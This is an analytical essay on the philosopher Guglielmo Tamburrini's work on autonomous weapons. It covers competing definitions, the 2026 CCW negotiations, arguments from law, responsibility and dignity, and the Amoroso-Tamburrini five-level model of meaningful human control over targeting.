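# Guglielmo Tamburrini on autonomous weapons, human control and AI nuclear risk

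## Tamburrini's career and the debate over what an autonomous weapon is

Guglielmo Tamburrini is an Italian philosopher of science and technology at the University of Naples Federico II. He writes on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence, and much of his recent work concerns war, mainly autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. With Daniele Amoroso, professor of international law at the University of Cagliari, Tamburrini has argued that all weapons must stay under meaningful human control, which must be more than a formality and substantial enough to meet ethical and legal duties. He has also written on his own about how AI could make nuclear war more likely.

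### From philosophy of science to arms control

Tamburrini's early research dealt with the theory of computation and its place in explanations of the mind. He then worked with the philosopher Edoardo Datteri on robots as scientific models. To test a hypothesis about how an animal follows a scent, for example, a biologist can build a robot that works as the hypothesis describes and compare its movements with the animal's. In a 2007 article, Datteri and Tamburrini asked when such a comparison is good evidence. The robot's behavior depends on the mechanism under test, but also on construction details that have no counterpart in the animal and on disturbances in the surroundings, so a match or mismatch proves little until the experimenter has dealt with these other influences.

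If even a laboratory robot is hard to predict from a description of its internal workings, a robot that learns and operates among people is harder still. These limits on prediction affect what the robot's makers and users can fairly be held responsible for. Tamburrini took up this theme in "Robot ethics: a view from the philosophy of science" (2009). By then he had coordinated ETHICBOTS, a project on the ethics of human interaction with robots, bionic devices and software agents, funded by the European Union from 2005 to 2008.

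Tamburrini has also written about other technologies. With Datteri, he examined how health care robots affect patients' autonomy and physical integrity. In his work on brain-computer interfaces, he asked who acts and who is responsible when a device interprets a user's neural signals and carries out part of the action itself. In an article on AI's carbon footprint, he proposed research competitions that would reward energy efficiency as well as accuracy. His book *Etica delle macchine* (2020) introduces Italian readers to the moral dilemmas of robotics and AI, including those raised by self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

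Tamburrini is also an advocate. He belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of academics that helped to launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and to USPID, the Italian scientists' union for disarmament. He gave both affiliations in *Ethical and legal reasons for banning Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Tamburrini 2017), a lecture to a winter school on disarmament in the Italian Alps. Despite its title, the lecture ended with the idea of different degrees of human control for different weapons, which he and Amoroso later developed.

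In September 2025 USPID and the Rome research institute Archivio Disarmo published a survey of military AI, with a contribution from Italy's foreign ministry that did not imply endorsement of the survey's views. Tamburrini wrote the opening chapter, on human control of autonomous weapons and of decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions for people to approve. Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues (2025) write in the summary of *Lo stato dell’Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione* that speed, complex surroundings and mental pressure weaken human control over both kinds of system, and that nominal supervision can become passive delegation.

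### Three definitions and their troubles

Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends on the definition. Tamburrini illustrated this in the 2017 lecture with the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot that identifies and tracks people. Its operators can also set it to fire without a human command. In that mode, it counted as autonomous under the American definition of the time but not under the British one.

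In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) treat these two definitions as opposite ends of the debate. The British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and of acting on that understanding. No existing or foreseeable weapon met this condition, so a diplomat who adopted it could conclude that regulation was premature. Tamburrini had argued in 2017 that, by the British definition, the diplomats who had been meeting in Geneva since 2014 had discussed only futuristic weapons.

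Amoroso and Tamburrini also find two flaws in the reasoning behind the British definition. The ministry classed existing weapons that work without human control as merely "automated", reasoning that they follow predefined rules. But engineers use machine learning to build systems that respond to sensor data without anyone having written the rules of response. Such a weapon is not "automated" in the ministry's sense, and it does not understand intent either, so it fits neither of the ministry's categories. The ministry also held that anyone who knows an automated weapon's rules can foresee what it will do. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that a machine's behaviour depends on both its rules and its environment, and that war in a city keeps producing situations the machine's programmers did not expect.

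The US Department of Defense took a functional approach. Under its directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This condition does not concern understanding, learning or predictability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch use nearly the same wording, though they want far stricter rules than the US does. Amoroso (2025) points out in *The legality of autonomous weapons systems under international humanitarian law* that AI makes more sophisticated autonomy possible, but a weapon can meet the condition without it.

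Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the American definition is so broad that it covers weapons that raise very different moral questions. It includes Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, the British Brimstone missile in one of its modes, and arguably landmines. It also includes the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can circle over an area for up to nine hours in search of enemy radar to destroy. No government has challenged Iron Dome's autonomy in international forums, because the system is a defense against objects. The Harpy NG, however, discriminates poorly, and civilians may enter the area long after its operators have launched it.

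Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher and a co-founder of ICRAC, tried to find a middle way. He defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify and choose targets without human oversight and is "sufficiently complex" that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. This definition excludes landmines but still covers the weapons that worry people. Amoroso and Tamburrini find the idea appealing but unusable as it stands. Complexity might be physical, computational or cognitive, or might lie in the surroundings, and nobody has proposed a way to measure it or a threshold. A threshold high enough to exclude harmless devices could also exclude the Harpy NG, which is troubling even though it is fairly simple.

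They therefore keep the American condition but treat it as "necessary (but not sufficient)" for the kind of autonomy that matters ethically. A weapon that cannot select and attack targets by itself falls outside the debate over autonomous weapons, while one that meets the condition needs further moral inquiry. Tamburrini had already used the condition this way in the 2017 lecture, where his slide described a weapon as autonomous "only if" it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That wording leaves open whether every weapon with that capacity is autonomous. The condition is useful because it identifies the two tasks over which people disagree, selecting a target and attacking it, which the ICRC calls the critical functions.

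In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons had exposed the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapon", and called for an update of the existing definitions.

### What the law asks of an attacker

The two functions are critical because the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, attaches duties to them. This law governs conduct in war, whoever started it, and three of its principles apply to every attack. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and to spare civilians as well as fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take the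 steps available to them to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

Amoroso breaks the proportionality test into three steps: estimating the harm to civilians, evaluating the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. Armed forces already use software for much of the estimate, such as blast radius and damage to nearby buildings. Amoroso regards the other two steps, which involve assigning value, as far less open to automation. Distinguishing military from civilian targets is also only partly open to automation. A machine can home in on a radar signal or recognize a tank, but judging whether a school has become a weapons depot, or whether a civilian has joined the fighting, requires an understanding of function and context that Amoroso in 2025 considered beyond current AI.

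Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also obliges its parties to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both carry out reviews. For most weapons, reviewers examine the weapon itself, for instance whether it causes unnecessary suffering. An autonomous weapon completes the whole targeting process, so reviewers must also ask whether it can follow the rules of targeting, and where, since a system that can follow them in an empty desert may be unable to do so in a town.

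### From "what is autonomy?" to "what control is owed?"

If a weapon's lawfulness depends on the circumstances, defining the weapon settles little. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore propose asking what kinds and levels of human control people ought to exercise over weapons in general, without drawing a line between automation and autonomy. They credit a British organization called Article 36 with bringing the phrase "meaningful human control" to the center of the discussion.

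They give several reasons for its success with governments that had resisted a ban. People without technical training can understand it. It is usefully vague, so states with different aims can adopt the same words. It also replaces a hard problem of definition with a problem about norms, which they thought negotiators were more likely to solve. Asking about control also brings more systems into the debate. A targeting program whose proposals an officer approves in seconds is not an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but one can still ask whether the officer's control is meaningful.

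Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that vagueness has drawbacks. In 2019 the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Their consensus went no further, and even supporters of meaningful human control disagreed about what made it meaningful.

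In a companion article on the diplomatic debate, *In Search of the 'Human Element'*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) sort the international disputes into three kinds: how autonomous weapons differ from others, why their destructive force is especially troubling, and what states can do about it. They find a shared concern with preserving a human element in the use of force, and they recommend an approach that is "differentiated", "principled" and "prudential". Under this approach, control should vary with the weapon and its use, always preserve certain roles for people, and be strict by default where the machine's behavior is uncertain. They thought this could lead to a legally binding instrument covering all weapons systems, possibly as a sixth protocol to the CCW.

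### Where the treaty talks stand

No such protocol exists. CCW members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2023 they instructed a group of government experts to draw up elements of an instrument, leaving open whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and circulated successive drafts. By September 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states regarded the work as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier.

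The group adopted its report that month, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the report's definition as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. This definition takes the same functional approach as the American one and omits the British requirement of understanding.

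The definition's breadth is again a problem. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components. That phrase excluded, for example, a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery which can fire without it. Under the looser wording, parts of a sensor network might count as parts of a weapon merely because they could contribute to targeting, and states might then have to submit them to legal review. The definition is also narrow, because it is confined to loss of life. In his 2017 lecture, Tamburrini included among the dangers swarms that destroy vital infrastructure, and the definition does not clearly cover such an attack, which could destabilize a region without killing anyone directly.

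Human Rights Watch judged the report incomplete but sufficient to begin negotiations, and looked to the CCW's Review Conference in November (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Deen reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates there to move toward a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

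Løvold (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Over the following days, the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and finally just an instrument. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m. they were gone, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status.

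Løvold clearly wanted a treaty and relies partly on hearsay for the closed sessions, but other reports agree on the result. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports no firm commitment. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists Israel, Russia and the United States among the opponents.

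These events do not fit well with the 2021 forecast by Amoroso and Tamburrini, who expected definitions to be the obstacle and norms of control to be the easier subject. In 2026 states agreed on a loose definition but then failed to open negotiations on rules. Still, the final dispute was over whether to accept binding law at all, and a better account of human control would not by itself have removed Russia's objection.

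Supporters of a treaty may now turn to another forum, as Løvold expects. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution, 163 states have supported one on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can convene treaty negotiations that no single government can veto.

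## The arguments for keeping humans in charge of targeting

The governments that met in Geneva in November 2026 disagreed over whether to accept binding rules at all. Tamburrini's case for such rules combines several arguments, which Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017) brought together in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*. Three are deontological, meaning they rest on duties and rights regardless of the overall outcome. They concern obedience to the law of war, responsibility for war crimes, and human dignity. Another is consequentialist and concerns the effects of autonomous weapons on peace.

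### Obeying the law of war

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made an early and influential case for autonomous weapons. He argued that soldiers have a poor record of obeying the law of war, partly because of fear, anger and frustration, which robots don't feel. A robot also has no life to protect, so its programmers can make it hold fire until an enemy's hostile intent is beyond doubt. Arkin did not think such robots were close. Tamburrini (2018) notes in *Per la messa al bando delle armi autonome* ("For a ban on autonomous weapons") that Arkin favored a moratorium until tests showed that a weapon would very probably respect the law as well as competent, well-trained soldiers do.

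Tamburrini accepts that standard and derives a duty for commanders from it:

1. A commander may order an attack only with good reason to expect that it will respect distinction, proportionality and precaution.
2. In many battlefield situations, nobody has good reason to expect this of an autonomous weapon, now or in the foreseeable future.
3. In those situations, commanders must therefore refuse to use a weapon that no human operator controls.

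Much of the dispute is about what machines can do. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2018 report that Tamburrini wrote with Amoroso, Sauer and other colleagues for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, describes the limits of the Harpy, a radar-seeking weapon. The Harpy compares a radar signal with a database of friendly ones and dives at the source if it finds no match. It cannot distinguish an anti-aircraft battery's radar from one on the roof of a school.

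The report also argues that autonomous weapons could break the law even where there are no civilians, as in a battle on the high seas. The law forbids attacks on sailors who are wounded, shipwrecked or surrendering, and people surrender in ways that programmers may not expect. Testing can prove that a weapon is unfit, but passing the tests isn't enough to prove it fit, because they cover only the circumstances the testers thought of, and an enemy will try to create others.

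Some of these limits may be temporary. In 2017 Amoroso and Tamburrini quoted a roboticist's 2011 remark that drones could not tell a sleeping dog from a bush at noon, but image recognition has improved greatly since then. If machines come to make fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers do, insisting on human control might lead to more civilian deaths.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that better average performance does not mean a better result in every situation, because machines err differently from people. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) illustrates this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people barely notice, yet a machine misclassifies them. After small changes to the images, one system took a school bus for an ostrich and another took a turtle for a rifle. Other researchers used a cheap projector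 to alter the light on a stop sign, and a system read it as a 30 mph speed limit. An enemy could use such tricks to turn a weapon against civilians or the side that deployed it.

Computer scientists call the underlying difference between human and machine perception the "semantic gap." A person who sees a school bus knows what it is for and who is likely to be inside, whereas an image classifier has learned which pixel patterns tend to go with the label "school bus" in its training pictures. A change that means nothing to a person can disrupt those patterns, so the system may identify thousands of buses correctly and get the next one wildly wrong.

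The bus result dates from 2014 and the turtle result from 2018. Both concerned image classifiers, not weapons, and the researchers altered the pictures to fool the systems, so the results do not show how often a machine would err in ordinary use. They do support the point that high average accuracy can hide mistakes no person would make. In war, an enemy has good reason to look for such mistakes. Amoroso and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no patch was available, because the weakness is inherent in deep learning, the method behind most current image recognition. An enemy could also corrupt the data a system learns from.

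How far this answers Arkin depends on what the human does. Suppose soldiers wrongly hit civilians in 20 of every 1,000 attacks and a machine does so in 10, but a soldier would have spotted 4 of the machine's errors at a glance. Replacing the soldiers with the machine would cut the errors from 20 to 10, and adding a person who can stop the machine would cut them to 6. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this person a fail-safe actor, and the duty of precaution supports the role. The added benefit disappears if the person has no time to look or often overrules the machine when it is right.

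Robert Sparrow, whose definition of autonomous weapons Amoroso and Tamburrini had found unusable, criticizes Arkin on other grounds. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow argues that testing whether weapons do better than people typically do relies on a controversial and essentially consequentialist moral framework. If each attacker has a duty not to kill civilians, killing fewer than others do is no excuse. But Sparrow thinks the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics usually admit, because confining a weapon makes it easier to tell legitimate targets from others.

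### Answering for a war crime

Tamburrini came to the problem of responsibility through civilian robots. In *Learning robots and human responsibility* (2006), Dante Marino and Tamburrini examined how far anyone can predict the behavior of a robot that learns from experience, and what this implies for moral responsibility and liability when the robot causes damage. For civilian accidents the law has a partial answer, since it can make a producer or owner pay without proof of fault. War crimes are harder, because a court must establish the accused person's state of mind:

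1. When an attack amounts to a war crime, some individual must be open to punishment for it.
2. A court can convict an individual only if that person acted with intent or knowledge.
3. If a weapon selects and attacks the target by itself, it may happen that nobody involved had either.
4. People must therefore keep enough control over these functions for a court to be able to assign responsibility justly.

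Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is also enough under customary international law. The statute of the International Criminal Court leaves recklessness out of its general rule on the mental element.

To show how responsibility can be lost, Amoroso and Tamburrini imagine a drone that fails to recognize certain civilian buildings in 5% of cases. The manufacturer falsifies the test results to show 0.5%. The defense secretary passes the drone on with a general warning to be careful near civilian objects but leaves out the failure rate. A commander interprets the warning loosely and sends the drone over a sparsely populated area, where it bombs a hospital. Everyone in the chain did something wrong, but Amoroso and Tamburrini think it would be unfair to charge any of them with a war crime. The example is weaker than it looks because the manufacturer committed a serious fraud, but it does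 show that being to blame for misconduct that led to the bombing is different from being guilty of the bombing itself.

The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks a conscientious commander closes the responsibility gap. Such a commander uses an autonomous weapon only where it can identify conditions sufficient to make killing permissible, and is responsible for the harm if the weapon goes into action anywhere else. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander has the necessary control over an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur without that order. The outcome may itself be probabilistic, so the commander need not exclude all risk.

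Amoroso and Tamburrini test these proposals on the Harpy. Suppose a commander launches one over empty countryside where only military radars are operating. Hours later, the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a village school. The munition picks up the signal and attacks, killing children. By Himmelreich's test, the commander controlled the destruction of a radar but not the deaths, because the same order would have harmed no civilians if the radar had stayed where it was. The commander can also plausibly tell a court that nobody could have known.

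Burri could answer that radars are known to move, so launching a weapon that searches for hours was itself careless. But if commanders are responsible for whatever enters the area, they can safely use such weapons only where they can rule out changes of this kind or call off the attack. That is close to the control Amoroso and Tamburrini demand. The Harpy case therefore shows how strict the condition would have to be, more than it refutes Burri.

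A more troublesome objection is that there could be fewer true responsibility gaps than Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest. They have in mind attacks that would be criminal if a person had made the same targeting decision. But a pilot who honestly mistakes a school for a barracks lacks intent and knowledge too, and commits no war crime. A machine has no state of mind to compare with a person's, and many of its errors may resemble the pilot's mistake more than a crime. Simpson and Müller (2016) go further in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, denying that responsibility is the crucial moral question and asking instead whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly.

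Two legal remedies might seem to make the argument unnecessary. The first is command responsibility, under which superiors are guilty of their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. In the 2018 report, Amoroso and colleagues object that this doctrine presupposes a subordinate whose conduct the commander knows or can predict. The second is to make the state pay for all the harm its autonomous weapons do to civilians, even if no one was at fault.

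Amoroso and Tamburrini reject state liability as a substitute for individual criminal responsibility. Compensation from a state repairs harm, while a criminal conviction punishes a person and declares the act wrong on behalf of the international community. They cite the Nuremberg Tribunal's statement that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". The threat of criminal punishment also gives an individual officer much more reason to be careful than the prospect of a ministry paying compensation. Victims can still be compensated, but some person must also remain answerable, a role that Amoroso and Tamburrini call the accountability attractor.

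### Killing without a human decision

The dignity argument would apply even to a weapon that never broke the law. Tamburrini set it out in his 2017 lecture in a form he took from the philosopher Peter Asaro:

1. Killing someone can be morally right only when the decision to do so is not arbitrary.
2. A decision to kill is not arbitrary only if it involves human control and conscientious evaluation.
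3. When an autonomous weapon kills, it does so without such control and evaluation.
4. The use of lethal autonomous weapons is therefore morally unjustified.

While this version is about the attacker's duties, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, based the argument on the victim's rights. People who face a human enemy can at least hope for mercy. A machine acts on rules that someone wrote in advance or that it extracted from past data, and its target cannot appeal to anyone's humanity.

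Burri rejects this, arguing that a robot whose algorithms lead it to attack an enemy soldier is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this reduces a decision over life and death to a check on whether the target is legitimate. A soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy can still decide not to, because that person's life has value. They also draw on Sparrow, who holds that even in war we must acknowledge the personhood of those we deal with. Sparrow argues that when a machine chooses the target, in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that a killing must be traceable to a human intention, and that a person must act as the moral agency enactor, the one who makes the decision.

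The lion is also a poor comparison because nobody sends it, whereas somebody does send a weapon. This difference helps Burri's argument as much as it hurts it. An officer who releases a missile to destroy any tank in a given valley intends to kill the crews, though not any crew in particular. A gunner who shells a trench without seeing who is in it has the same kind of general intention. If that is enough, many autonomous attacks satisfy the requirement, but much ordinary warfare fails it if the intention must concern each individual victim.

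Landmines illustrate the difficulty. An antipersonnel mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after a soldier laid it. Nobody evaluates the victim, and the victim cannot appeal for mercy, so Asaro's premises rule out the mine at least as firmly as they rule out a robot. Tamburrini could accept this, since most states have already banned antipersonnel mines by treaty, although mainly because of the harm to civilians. But then the objection has little to do with artificial intelligence, and it also counts against antivehicle mines, which most armies regard as lawful.

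Alternatively, one could say that a mine decides nothing, so the decision remains with the person who laid it. The same could then be true of the Harpy, which only reacts to a signal. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention landmines only as a problem for the American definition of autonomy. But they accept that some limited forms of autonomous targeting are compatible with dignity, which suggests they think the intention can be general if the time, place and type of target are narrow enough.

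### From the battlefield to world peace

All three deontological arguments concern harm to people. They do not apply to a duel between two unmanned submarines or an attack on a military satellite, even if either could start a war. Tamburrini (2016) addressed effects of this kind in the chapter *On banning autonomous weapons systems: from deontological to wide consequentialist reasons*. He supports a moratorium for as long as the weapons cannot reliably comply with the law, and then looks for grounds for a permanent ban.

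Arkin's argument is narrow, because it compares only battlefield casualties with and without robots. This comparison is enough only if everything outside the battlefield stays the same, and Tamburrini thinks it would not. Wide consequentialist reasons include the effects on arms races, the number of wars and stability between states, including the nuclear balance. Autonomous weapons would be fairly cheap, so they could spread to repressive governments and terrorists, who might use the weapons' ability to discriminate between people for ethnic cleansing. Robot soldiers would also not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. And if fewer of their own soldiers died, governments would find it easier to start wars, and the deaths in those additional wars could cancel out the lives saved in each war.

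Amoroso and Tamburrini point to 2013, when the American and British governments gave up plans to attack Syria, apparently because the public and legislators opposed them. They fear that robots would weaken this restraint. But remotely piloted drones also keep soldiers out of danger, and Datteri and Tamburrini had earlier discussed the same effect in connection with American drones in Libya in 2011. The worry therefore applies to unmanned weapons in general, and human control of each strike would not remove it. Amoroso and Tamburrini also concede that export controls could limit the spread of the weapons, and that purely defensive systems need not be destabilizing. Their judgment that the dangers outweigh the lives saved is plausible, but they offer no estimate of either.

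The two kinds of reasons can conflict. A sentry gun on a closed border might save lives without destabilizing the region, so a consequentialist could approve of it, but the dignity argument forbids letting it kill without a human decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini resolve such conflicts with two rules. Under the priority rule, good consequences never override a deontological argument that applies, so the sentry gun needs human approval to fire. Under the default rule, wide consequences decide when no deontological argument applies. An unmanned attack on an empty installation violates nobody's dignity, but the default rule could still prohibit it if it threatens peace.

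Amoroso and Tamburrini defend the priority rule on legal as well as ethical grounds. Some norms of international law, called *jus cogens*, allow no exceptions for a greater good, and they count the basic principles of humanitarian, human rights and criminal law among these norms. The default rule rests on preserving peace and security, which is a purpose of the UN Charter. The argument is weakest when the principles are applied. States may agree that human dignity is inviolable but disagree about whether a machine violates it by selecting a lawful target, and the priority rule cannot settle that question.

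### If machines outperform soldiers

The argument from lawful conduct would be much weaker if machines obeyed the law better than soldiers do. Tamburrini says that this argument depends on the present state of technology and so supports a moratorium, not a permanent ban. If machines were better only on average, a person would still be useful for catching their strange errors. That reason for keeping a person would disappear if machines were better in every kind of situation.

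The responsibility argument would still hold in principle, since even an excellent machine could commit an atrocity for which nobody was answerable. Such cases would be rarer, though, and a government might accept a few unpunished atrocities in return for many fewer civilian deaths. The dignity argument does not depend on how well the machine performs. It also supports a practical objection to Arkin, because a machine that killed every lawful target would kill some people whom a merciful soldier would have spared.

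Wide consequentialist reasons could become stronger, because states would compete harder for weapons that worked well. These reasons would also become easier to test as evidence about wars and arms races replaced prediction. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024), an article in *Ethics and Armed Forces*, assigns the burden of proof similarly. Defenders of autonomous weapons must show that the weapons can comply with the laws of war, and supporters of a ban must prove their remaining objections. The article finds that supporters of a ban have not yet done so.

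## What meaningful human control requires

Tamburrini and Amoroso use their arguments against machine targeting to work out how much control people must keep over a particular weapon. They set out a first version of their normative model of control for ICRAC in 2019, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, and revised it in a 2021 article.

### Three roles and five levels

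Those arguments support three roles, which the model reserves for people. Fail-safe actors catch the machine's errors, accountability attractors remain answerable for the attack, and moral agency enactors make the decisions that affect the life, body or property of others.

Amoroso and Tamburrini call the model "principled" because people keep all three roles in every case, "differentiated" because the amount of control varies, and "prudential" because control is strict by default.

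To compare amounts of control, they adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- **L1:** A person selects the target and starts the attack.
- **L2:** A program suggests alternative targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
- **L3:** A program selects the target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
- **L4:** A program selects and attacks the target, but a person supervises and can stop it.
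- **L5:** A program selects and attacks targets according to the goals of the mission, with no human involvement after activation.

If a distracted or overloaded operator does nothing, the attack is delayed at L3 but goes ahead at L4.

Amoroso and Tamburrini make L1 or L2 the default and allow looser control only where states have agreed on an exception for a specific kind of weapon and use. They rule out L5 because limits that a commander sets before launch do not normally amount to meaningful control. They could accept it if the limits on area and time were so tight that one could reliably trace each targeting decision to a person.

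### Bridge rules

Each exception takes the form of a bridge rule, an if-then rule that connects the general principles to a particular weapon. The "if" part covers three kinds of properties:

- **What** the weapon is for: attack or defense, objects or people, and targets that planners chose in advance or targets that turn up during the mission.
- **Where** it operates: how quickly the surroundings change, and whether civilians, friendly forces or hostile machines are present.
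- **How** it works: its sensors, its movement and its processing of information, which affect how far people can predict and control it.

The "then" part states the level of control. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are orderly enough, then L4 is sufficient.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider L4 only for weapons of that kind. They would consider L3 in two situations. In one, planners have already chosen a target they know exists, and the operator only confirms that nothing relevant has changed. In the other, the weapon attacks people or crewed vehicles in a place without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas. A weapon that can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm is less predictable, which is a reason to prefer L1 or L2.

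A level of control means little if operators cannot understand the machine, so they need information they can interpret, an explanation of why the machine proposes an attack, and training in its limits. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledged that deep neural networks mostly could not provide such explanations. They concluded that weapons that could not provide them were incompatible with meaningful human control, which would exclude many AI weapons whatever their level of control.

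### Three weapons under the model

Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, is the clearest candidate for L4. Its operators position it, mark out the area to protect and let it respond by itself, but they can switch it off. In their 2019 paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini admit that some defenses must react faster than any person can follow. They suggest a special regime for such systems, perhaps with a display that uses colors to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. An operator might notice a run of errors and shut the system down, but could hardly prevent the first error. The case for L4 therefore depends more on rockets being unoccupied than on the operator's ability to switch the system off.

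The 2019 version allowed L4 for any purely defensive weapon. The 2021 version allows it only for defense against objects, so a system that protects a base by shooting down crewed aircraft no longer qualifies.

The Super aEgis II is a South Korean sentry gun for the Korean demilitarized zone that can reportedly work without human control. It is defensive, but its targets are people, which rules out L4. Because the zone is supposed to be free of civilians, states could agree to allow L3. Before each attack, a person would then have to check whether the target was wounded or trying to surrender, and whether it was a civilian in the zone after all, such as someone crossing it to defect.

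The British Brimstone missile is harder to classify. Most "fire-and-forget" missiles home in on a target that a person has picked, which is L1. Amoroso and Tamburrini also assign L1 to a salvo of missiles that divide a particular line of tanks among themselves, since a person chose the whole line. But the Brimstone can also search a "kill box", an area the operator marks out, and attack what it finds. It cannot loiter, so the operator must already believe that the box contains valid targets, or the missile would be wasted. Amoroso and Tamburrini still conclude that the missile makes the targeting decision, and they would not grant it an exception.

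They call this a borderline case, and their supporting evidence is modest. An earlier Brimstone worked only in autonomous mode, which did not fit the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification to let a person select the target with a laser. The request shows that the air force, one of the missile's main users, found offensive autonomy unacceptable in that campaign, but not necessarily everywhere. The modified missile kept its autonomous mode.

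### The Dutch and Red Cross alternatives

The Dutch government has defended a much looser standard, the "wider loop", under which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this can work for a known target, such as a bridge on a map. It does not work for targets that appear during the mission, because the state still has a duty to protect civilians after launch but none of its agents can act on it.

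They also reject a ban on all autonomy, because it would outlaw Iron Dome and similar defenses. They would not require L4 for everything either. Faster weapons give a supervisor less time to object, and people are especially likely to defer to a machine when their only task is to overrule it.

The Red Cross proposal of 2021 is closer to their own. It would ban autonomous weapons that attack people directly, and those whose effects users cannot predict, understand and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only military objects, with limits on the duration, area and scale of their use, and with supervision by a person who could intervene in time. In his chapter for the 2025 survey by Battistelli and colleagues, Tamburrini writes that such two-tier plans have far more support among states than a total ban.

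The proposals differ in what they allow by default. Under the Red Cross plan, an autonomous weapon that neither ban covers is lawful if its user respects the restrictions. Under the Amoroso-Tamburrini model, it needs L1 or L2 control until states agree otherwise. For example, the Harpy attacks radars and not people. If its effects counted as predictable, the Red Cross rules might permit a short, supervised flight over a small area. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose each radar unless states had agreed to an exception. They concede that the Red Cross restrictions would also lead to strict control in most cases. Their default matters most for new weapons, because it would prevent a government from using a gap in the rules to deploy one on its own authority.

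### Is this a ban under another name?

Wood (2026) argues that some accounts of meaningful human control are "bans in disguise" because they implicitly rule out ever using an autonomous weapon autonomously. Amoroso and Tamburrini's account largely fits this description, except that its restrictions are explicit. It excludes L5 and allows L4 only for defense against objects, so almost no offensive weapon would be allowed to choose its own targets.

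Wood thinks people can control a weapon by setting limits before they release it. He imagines a smart thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels and adjusts the office temperature. The owner can change the settings only in the morning, and forgets that a colleague who gets ill in cold rooms is coming to visit. When the thermostat lowers the temperature, the owner is at fault, but the thermostat was under the owner's control throughout. A weapon can likewise carry out its user's will after the user has lost contact with it.

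The office comparison is persuasive where the user could have foreseen the problem, but it doesn't account for an enemy's actions. In the Harpy example, the enemy moves a radar next to a school after the launch, and the commander's limits no longer serve their purpose. Amoroso and Tamburrini already accept prior limits if they are tight enough, so their disagreement with Wood is partly about how tight the limits must be. Neither the 2019 nor the 2021 version gives a maximum area or flight time, and the Brimstone example shows how important such a maximum is.

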